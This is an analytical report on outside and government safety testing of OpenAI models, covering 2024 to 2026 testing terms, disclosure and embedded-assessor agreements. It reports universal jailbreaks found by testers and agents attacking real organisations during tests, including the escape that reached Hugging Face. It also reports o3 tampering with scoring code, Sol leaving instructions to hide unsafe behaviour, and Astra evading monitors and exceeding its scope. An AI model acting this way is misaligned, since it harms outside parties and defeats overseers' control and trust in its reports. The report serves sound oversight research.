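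OpenAI argued that in practice, anyone developing the jailbreak would have set off many warnings and been banned, a risk the institute's testers did not face. Such warnings and bans are a reasonable defence against someone working alone through trial and error. They are weaker against an attacker who gets a finished technique from someone else, because most of the warnings would come while the inventor was developing it. No publicly known agreement required OpenAI to wait for a fix before release, but it did at least disclose the problem.

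Other outside testers found less. FAR.AI, a research group, spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the monitoring, but using it made the model's answers much worse. OpenAI also hired 19 people with biology doctorates, who reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours. OpenAI thought three of the reports included information that would be useful for making a weapon, but said the monitor would have blocked them.

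The UK institute had months to work and much more inside information than an ordinary attacker. This probably explains why it found a complete bypass that FAR.AI did not, although the testers' skills may also have differed. Without that time and information, a criminal would probably have had more trouble finding the bypass.

Towards the end of the testing, according to OpenAI, finding a universal attack on all the layers took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger than before, but OpenAI's summary includes no finding by the institute that they were strong enough for release.

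### Which other releases the institutes saw first

OpenAI has mentioned government access in several announcements and system cards. They give a partial record of what the institutes received or tested.

| Release | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Research version | Research version |
| o1, December 2024 | Cyber, biology, software and AI development | Cyber, biology, software and AI development |
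| o3-mini, January 2025 | Not named among outside red-teamers | Not named among outside red-teamers |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Cyber and biology | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, early safeguards |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | No system card |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Biological safeguards; product security after release | Biological safeguards |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards | Cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards |

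The most notable gap is o3-mini. In its card, OpenAI (2025) described red-teaming by outside experts and a public jailbreaking contest run by the company Gray Swan, but did not name either institute in that section. An institute may still have tested the model. Although o3-mini was smaller and faster than o1, it was OpenAI's first model to reach Medium risk for acting autonomously, which gave governments a reason to test it.

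OpenAI gave the institutes early versions of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates. Access to the final candidates reduced the risk that the institutes would test something different from what customers got. OpenAI published none of the institutes' findings in the card, but it did summarise results from three private groups. One of these, the non-profit METR, found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored it. OpenAI was therefore willing to publish unflattering results from outsiders, but it did not explain why the government results were missing. The institutes may have wanted to keep them private.

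In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI similarly reported the British findings on safeguards but did not give either institute's results on what the model could do. It also wrote that the US institute had received GPT-5 under a "newly signed, updated agreement". The 2024 memorandum had therefore changed by August 2025, nine months before NIST announced that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. It is unclear whether NIST was referring to this change or a later one.

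OpenAI gave more detail about its terms for outside testers in a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Its answers concerned o3, and it listed both government institutes among the testers. OpenAI said the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was more than two weeks but not more than three, which fits the 15 days METR's work took. If that answer covered the government institutes, neither had continuous access to o3 for more than three weeks.

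That April, the Financial Times had reported that testers were getting only days to test models. The answer partly addresses this, since at least one group had longer, though others may not have. OpenAI also said outside testers could use versions without filters or refusal training, and could send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a limit.

The terms on publication were stricter. Testers could publish freely about a released model if they tested it independently, but anything they learned while red-teaming before release was confidential or needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI did not say whether these terms applied to the institutes. If they did, a government could find a serious problem before a launch and still need the company's permission to publish it.

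OpenAI's answers compare fairly well with those of two other companies in the survey. Elon Musk's xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous capabilities before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported longer access and no limit on queries, but would not name its testers, so its answers are harder to check.

### Continuing work or one-off tests

After the summer of 2025, OpenAI concluded that ongoing collaborations "can go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Some evidence supports this. American testers changed their minds about two flaws after more analysis, and British testers found new weaknesses after OpenAI fixed earlier ones. A team with only a week before a launch could hardly have completed four rounds of attacks and fixes.

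The o1 test is a poor comparison because it measured the model's abilities. Such a test can show whether a model needs strong safeguards, while red-teaming shows whether the safeguards work. A long collaboration could also include a fixed test before each launch. Much of the British work that OpenAI praised took place before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so the evidence supports giving testers more time both before and after release.

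OpenAI said it had deliberately not tied the British work to any one launch. This let the institute keep improving the safeguards, but it also meant that OpenAI could release a model before the testers had finished. Continuing work of this kind could also weaken the testers' independence, because an institute that has spent months helping a company strengthen its safeguards may find it harder to say publicly that they are inadequate. There is no evidence that this happened in 2025.

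The best arrangement would probably be to test the final version before launch, publish the results, and keep testing the product with regular attacks for as long as people use it.

OpenAI's claim is hard to assess because almost all the details of the 2025 tests come from OpenAI, including the American attack's success rate, the one-day repair, the number of British reports and the British verdict on the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI provided in-depth access, including tools and non-public safeguard details, but it contains no findings and refers readers to OpenAI's post. The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), also refers readers to the companies for details, though it adds that the institute's work led to "concrete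 security improvements".

These endorsements make it unlikely that OpenAI's account is badly wrong, since officials would probably not have sent the public to a post they knew to be false. OpenAI's admission that it had not finished fixing a GPT-5 jailbreak also makes its account more credible. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, provided a little independent evidence. He told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak and that he had noticed many more guardrails in GPT-5 than in GPT-4, but he was talking about guardrails in general, not the biological safeguards that the UK institute tested.

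Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI left out about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, because the institutes published no detailed results for either. OpenAI wrote that some of the British reports led to various kinds of repairs, but did not say how many of the weaknesses it had fixed by September. For o1, readers can check the summary against the institutes' detailed results and see that its hacking score is wrong.

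## Government tests in 2026: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In the UK institute's tests in late 2024, o1 solved about a third of the apprentice-level hacking tasks. GPT-5.5, released in the spring of 2026, solved all of the institute's easier hacking tasks and sometimes broke through an entire simulated company network by itself. By that summer, OpenAI's models were capable enough that a government test could endanger people outside the laboratory.

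### GPT-5.5: a simulated break-in and an unconfirmed repair

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave each institute two versions of it, one representative of the launch model and one less likely to refuse requests about hacking. The American testers mostly used the first version and switched to the second when the first refused a request. In its accounts of these tests, OpenAI doesn't say how long either institute had the model.

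The US institute tested GPT-5.5's abilities in hacking and biology. It found the model better than earlier GPT models at a set of hacking challenges and at discovering software flaws. Its experts also tested the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming.

The UK institute set harder tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, in which case GPT-5.5 would have solved four more than GPT-5.4. The margins of error overlap.

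The institute's more realistic test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Before the release, GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported a higher figure of three in ten. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

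The rise from one success to three could be due to chance rather than an improvement in GPT-5.5. A model with a constant success rate of 20% would get one or no successes in about 38% of sets of ten attempts, and three or more in about 32%. The successes show that GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete the attack, which GPT-5.4 had failed to do.

The simulated company was also an easy target because its network was small, nobody was defending it, and the model started with access to it. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small businesses with weak security without human help if it already had access to their networks. The result is poor evidence of how the model would do against a bank with a security team. GPT-5.5 also failed on a second range, which simulated an industrial control system. But its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so an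 attacker who paid for more computing might do better.

AISI was running out of difficult tasks by then. It had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even under a tight computing limit, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A test that a model nearly always passes can't measure how much better the next model is.

The most troubling British finding was that the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that got prohibited answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the testers could not confirm that the final safeguards worked.

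OpenAI had some evidence that the final safeguards worked. They blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified, but this doesn't show whether they also blocked the institute's. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, and the company released the model.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of a government test changing an OpenAI product. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it delayed the launch so the institute could check the fix. A retest should not have taken long, since the testers already had the jailbreak and the list of queries.

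The British government disclosed more about GPT-5.5 than about ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, because its institute, AISI, published its own evaluation of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI published the American test results in its system card. In July the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to AISI, the assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking, a result that American officials had less reason to avoid publishing.

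### GPT-5.6 Sol and the tests on the live internet

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages in June and July 2026. The federal framework for reviewing models before release can't have set that schedule, because the White House didn't finish it until 3 August. Officials could still have examined Sol under OpenAI's agreement with the US institute, or informally asked the company to release it slowly.

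OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also argued that broad access to the model would make people safer. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which would give defenders an advantage if they could use it.

The UK institute was testing Sol by 25 July, with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block attempts to misuse it for hacking) switched off. Sol was already public, so these tests are not evidence that the institute had access to it before release.

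AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents used that access to target real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
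|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

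Sol's two actions were less serious. According to OpenAI (2026), the model used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside internet services. It also exposed a server holding attack code to the public internet. The code was meant for the simulated network, but the setup didn't work. OpenAI reported no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

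On 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on someone being vigilant. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

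The small numbers make it hard to compare the two companies' models. Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs and Mythos 5 in nine of 43, but most of Mythos 5's actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents also found what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent.

### Why the testers were exposed

No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had opened the connection itself, switched off the companies' classifiers, and had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

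AISI accepted much of this criticism. It wrote that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had recent reason to reconsider, because on 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, it had reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. But AISI's mistakes don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents went outside the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

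Irregular, a private security company that evaluates models for OpenAI, had a similar accident. It told OpenAI on 29 July that its supposedly isolated environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model, which had been told it had no internet access, broke into the real site and used credentials it found there.

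Outside testing carries a risk that ordinary use does not, because testers often work with reduced safeguards and give the model hard tasks, powerful tools and plenty of time. A government institute may therefore be running a more dangerous system than any customer can buy. Keeping tests inside the company would not have removed the risk, since OpenAI had its own accident that month with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

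The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that commentators had asked whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's involvement, since AISI had nothing to sell and had to explain why its own monitoring had failed.

AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and checks that agents can solve a task in the intended way. It also began auditing its past evaluations and planned an outside review by METR, the non-profit that had tested o3. OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards.

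OpenAI's review could make testing safer, but it could also make the tests less informative. A company that doesn't want a government to study an unrestricted model can now cite the incident as a respectable reason to refuse. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and the institute received GPT-6 Astra within weeks. But the institute has no published right to an unrestricted version.

### Astra in a simulated world

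For Astra, the institute built a test based on what had happened in July. It focused on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. This time nothing was connected to the internet, and other AI models simulated the websites, software projects and people that Astra dealt with.

The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Nobody asked it to attack anyone outside the exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the number fell to 2 in 500.

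The institute published more on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI said Astra did this "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". The 29.2% figure is so far from the card's 12% that the two probably cover different sets of runs or count different things, so they shouldn't be read as a trend.

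That seems to contradict OpenAI, which two days before the release called Astra its "most aligned model to date", partly because of a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. In that test, models worked on very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking an off-limits system. Sol tried to get into it in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

Both results can be right. OpenAI mainly claimed that Astra respects explicit restrictions, and the British figures support this, because a clearer rule almost eliminated the attacks. Astra was much less reliable when it had to work out that something was forbidden. It often considered the limits of its task in its written reasoning and then exceeded them. It often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated reply. Astra's greater skill could also explain part of the gap with Sol, since a more capable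 model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

Six days after the release, OpenAI edited the system card to clarify how its test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face attack. It added that finding no failures does not prove that a model is reliable.

The UK institute also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage, and Astra very rarely refused to help with such research.

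### What the percentages mean for customers

The institute measured the 29.2% rate by testing a pre-release version of Astra, without its classifiers, in a situation it deliberately chose as likely to prompt attacks on outsiders. Most people never give Astra a nearly impossible hacking challenge, so the rate does not show how often it attacks outsiders across all its conversations, or even across all its hacking tasks.

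OpenAI has a better, though imperfect, estimate of how often the models misbehave in everyday work. It had Astra and Sol each continue, in simulation, 54,218 programming tasks that its own staff had given to AI models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval or getting around security controls, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate was about 630 flags per million tasks. Very few of those would resemble an attack on a software project, but OpenAI operates at a scale where even rare misbehaviour will happen regularly.

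The public version also has protections that the institute's version lacked. Classifiers block many hacking requests, and a separate monitor watches for unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that if the monitor flags an action, ChatGPT may ask the user to review it, while software connected directly to the model stops. The British rates apply more closely to people who get Astra with fewer restrictions, including OpenAI's researchers and approved security testers.

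There are two reasons not to dismiss the results as artificial: real agents had done much the same on the live internet in July, and monitoring is becoming harder. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to try. The UK institute found that Astra might be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as before without writing out any reasoning.

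The main doubt about the results is that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly noticed faults in it. A model that attacks only simulated targets is much less dangerous than one that can't tell them from real ones. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits. The institute was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

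OpenAI did not disclose how long the institute had the model. It did disclose that Apollo Research, a private British group that studies deception, had three days to test a nearly final version. Apollo found that in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another, Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

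### Who decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It came to this view after internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, two days before releasing the model.

OpenAI based the rating on three kinds of evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts set Astra to work on a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks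 on both.

OpenAI's announcement mentions no government finding and no test by the US institute. The ranges that the UK's AISI described in May could not have shown whether Astra reached the Critical level, because that level concerns well-protected systems and the ranges had no active defences. A US agency could have tested Astra in secret under the new federal framework, and the result might have influenced OpenAI.

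On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The reported reason was OpenAI's own testing, in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The UK institute had studied the same kind of failure in GPT-6 Astra and published its results on the day the news broke.

The table sets out the main decisions and the reasons that OpenAI or the press gave for them.

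| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking | A jailbreak found by the UK institute |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| Slowed Astra's release and paused some internal work | OpenAI's preliminary evaluations |
| Rated Astra Critical and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities | OpenAI's benchmarks and expert tests |
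| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests, according to press reports |

Only the first decision followed a government finding. That decision changed the product but had no known effect on the launch date. OpenAI imposed the delays on itself, though it has complained of their "great cost".

Timing probably explains much of this. OpenAI can test a model throughout its development, while outsiders usually receive a nearly finished one. Problems they find then can still lead to a better filter, but OpenAI has already made the larger decisions about training and planned a launch. A government that wanted more influence would need earlier access or the power to delay the release.

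OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a commercially valuable model because of its own tests, but those are the hardest tests for outsiders to check. The public doesn't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope or what rate OpenAI would have accepted, though OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, which had exceeded its scope in a government test.

OpenAI kept releasing other models that autumn. Its *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra, which it documented as an addition to the GPT-6 Astra card. Seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem by then, outsiders would need to see both models' results on the same test, preferably the one the UK institute had already built.

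## The September 2026 accord and the promise of embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let some outsiders work inside the company, where they could learn more about its internal tests. Later that month, it signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits. Both promises followed an OpenAI test in July that went badly wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

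OpenAI let in three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The investigators had only six days on site, two at first and four more after OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis often missed important details or was wrong or overconfident.

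The attack exposed a weakness in the usual outside testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

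Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does this kind of work, but it is right that testing finished models can miss problems. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and testing a public product would not have revealed that. An embedded assessor might have noticed the gap, though nobody can know whether they would have done so in time.

### What METR and Redwood found in three weeks

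On 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, METR and Redwood began a separate pilot at the company. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring until 11 August. According to CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

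The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. A tester who can only send questions to a model would have had little chance of finding flaws like these.

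OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. Its statement did not cover other flaws, and METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Earlier that year, the British institute had also been unable to confirm OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to in some previous evaluations, so readers can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing on a subject or OpenAI removed what they found. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

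The findings describe the monitoring system as it was on 21 July and earlier. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the pilot, and said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards.

### Altman's pledge and what "employee-like" could mean

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator proposal, whatever its rivals did.

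Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. He promised them "employee-like access" to internal company systems, as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. That phrase is the most specific part of the pledge and the subject of most of the later dispute.

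OpenAI's employees don't all have the same access. Only certain staff can access its model weights, for example, so an assessor could have "employee-like access" without seeing everything. But most people would expect the phrase to include ordinary parts of a job, such as talking freely to colleagues and reading internal messages.

In October, METR suggested a more useful definition for experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones reports that METR wrote that assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI could check whether it met that standard by comparing an assessor's permissions with those of its own safety researchers.

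Apollo Research, a prospective assessor, interpreted the pledge broadly. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which Apollo published on 30 September 2026, says the companies committed to giving assessors employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

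OpenAI had by then published its own plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, summarised the document, which Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, wrote ten days after the pledge. It is based on two terms:

- A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. One example might be that a model does not try to disable its monitors during internal programming work.
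- A safety case is a structured argument, made up of such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It must include the remaining risks and uncertainties.

OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether the evidence supported its safety cases, check whether its staff had followed the conditions in those cases, and test its safeguards against jailbreaks and misuse. Companies would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

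This approach gives assessors a clear question to answer, and Apollo also favours organising assessments around claims. But it is narrower than general access. An employee who reads widely may find a problem that nobody thought to ask about, while an assessor checking an agreed claim may never see the relevant records.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee responsible for this work. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and is not enforceable as a contract.

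The accord fills one of the largest gaps in the July 2023 commitments, which included no promise to keep a model under control during an internal test. Rules on a company's internal controls could cover a test like the one in July. They also make it less important whether a model is "overall more powerful" than the frontier.

The companies also agreed in 2026 to have an outsider check their controls. The 2023 commitments included no such check.

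The accord is also narrower because its main duties don't include watermarks, rewards for reporting flaws or public reports on new models, all of which were in the 2023 list. It added an important developer, Elon Musk's xAI, which had not made the 2023 commitments. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection had made them but did not sign the accord.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who hires it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has noted that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they are subject to professional rules and regulators.

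Internal controls also rely on staff being willing to report problems. In October, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings showed the danger of this approach.

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders. People outside the company can't easily judge whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, they may make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor.

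### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. Apollo, METR and Transluce are non-profit or research groups that evaluate AI systems. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

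Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR is to study a large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | What happens inside models during training |
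| Length | Four months | None reported | Six weeks | None reported |
| Main access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Saved versions of one model, with training, test and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Contact with staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | None listed | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
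| Publication | Two reports, after redaction | After redaction, under OpenAI's general terms | One report, after redaction | Findings as the work continues |

Apollo's team is the largest of those whose size has been published. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

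OpenAI has already given Apollo a reason to doubt these claims by reporting that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions this finding in its account of the pilot.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI's reason is genuine without seeing the withheld information.

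Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi. Readers still might not know what information was missing.

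METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen. It can question saved versions of the model from different points in training, run its own experiments and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. The two sides have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

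Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will start in early December and review how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They can read models' raw written reasoning and use some of their own tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

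Transluce will not accept payment from OpenAI, which avoids the simplest conflict of interest, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Each team member still needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can complain to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so a serious finding should reach people with authority over the company even if the public never sees it.

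The most important restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack partly to an unreleased model. If Transluce found a similar danger in such a model, the agreement would prevent it from publishing those results.

It is useful for Transluce to study these tests because OpenAI relies on them to decide how far it can trust a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that artificial tests which seem realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise. OpenAI also found that models which often reason about how a test will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests had made those models look worse than they were. Other tests could make models look better than they are, and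 an outsider may be better placed than OpenAI to look for such tests.

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because it will help OpenAI improve its training rather than check the company's promises. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to monitor training, investigate unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, which could make OpenAI's models safer. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience", though Goodfire will also publish findings. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly declined.

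### How the terms compare with the pledge

The agreements match Altman's pledge most closely on technical material. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The new assessors can also examine training data and monitoring records, so they can look for the causes of a model's bad behaviour and check whether OpenAI noticed it.

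Some of this access predates the accord. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which developers let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI, which it could disclose only with their approval.

The terms are much further from the pledge on everything else an employee would normally have:

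- **Time.** An employee's access lasts as long as the job, while Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, understood Altman to have promised "continued" access.
- **Colleagues.** OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.
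- **Internal messages.** None of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.
- **Subject.** Each assessor has an agreed topic. Apollo's access is also limited to particular models and periods.

Apollo and Transluce can publish their own conclusions and explain whether redactions affected those conclusions, which gives the assessors more freedom than employees in this respect. They did not get this freedom by becoming more like employees, and outside evaluators had similar rights in some earlier work.

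Transluce describes its access under its agreement as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI had therefore not fulfilled the pledge by the time it announced the programme. Altman appears to have set no deadline, so he could still fulfil it later.

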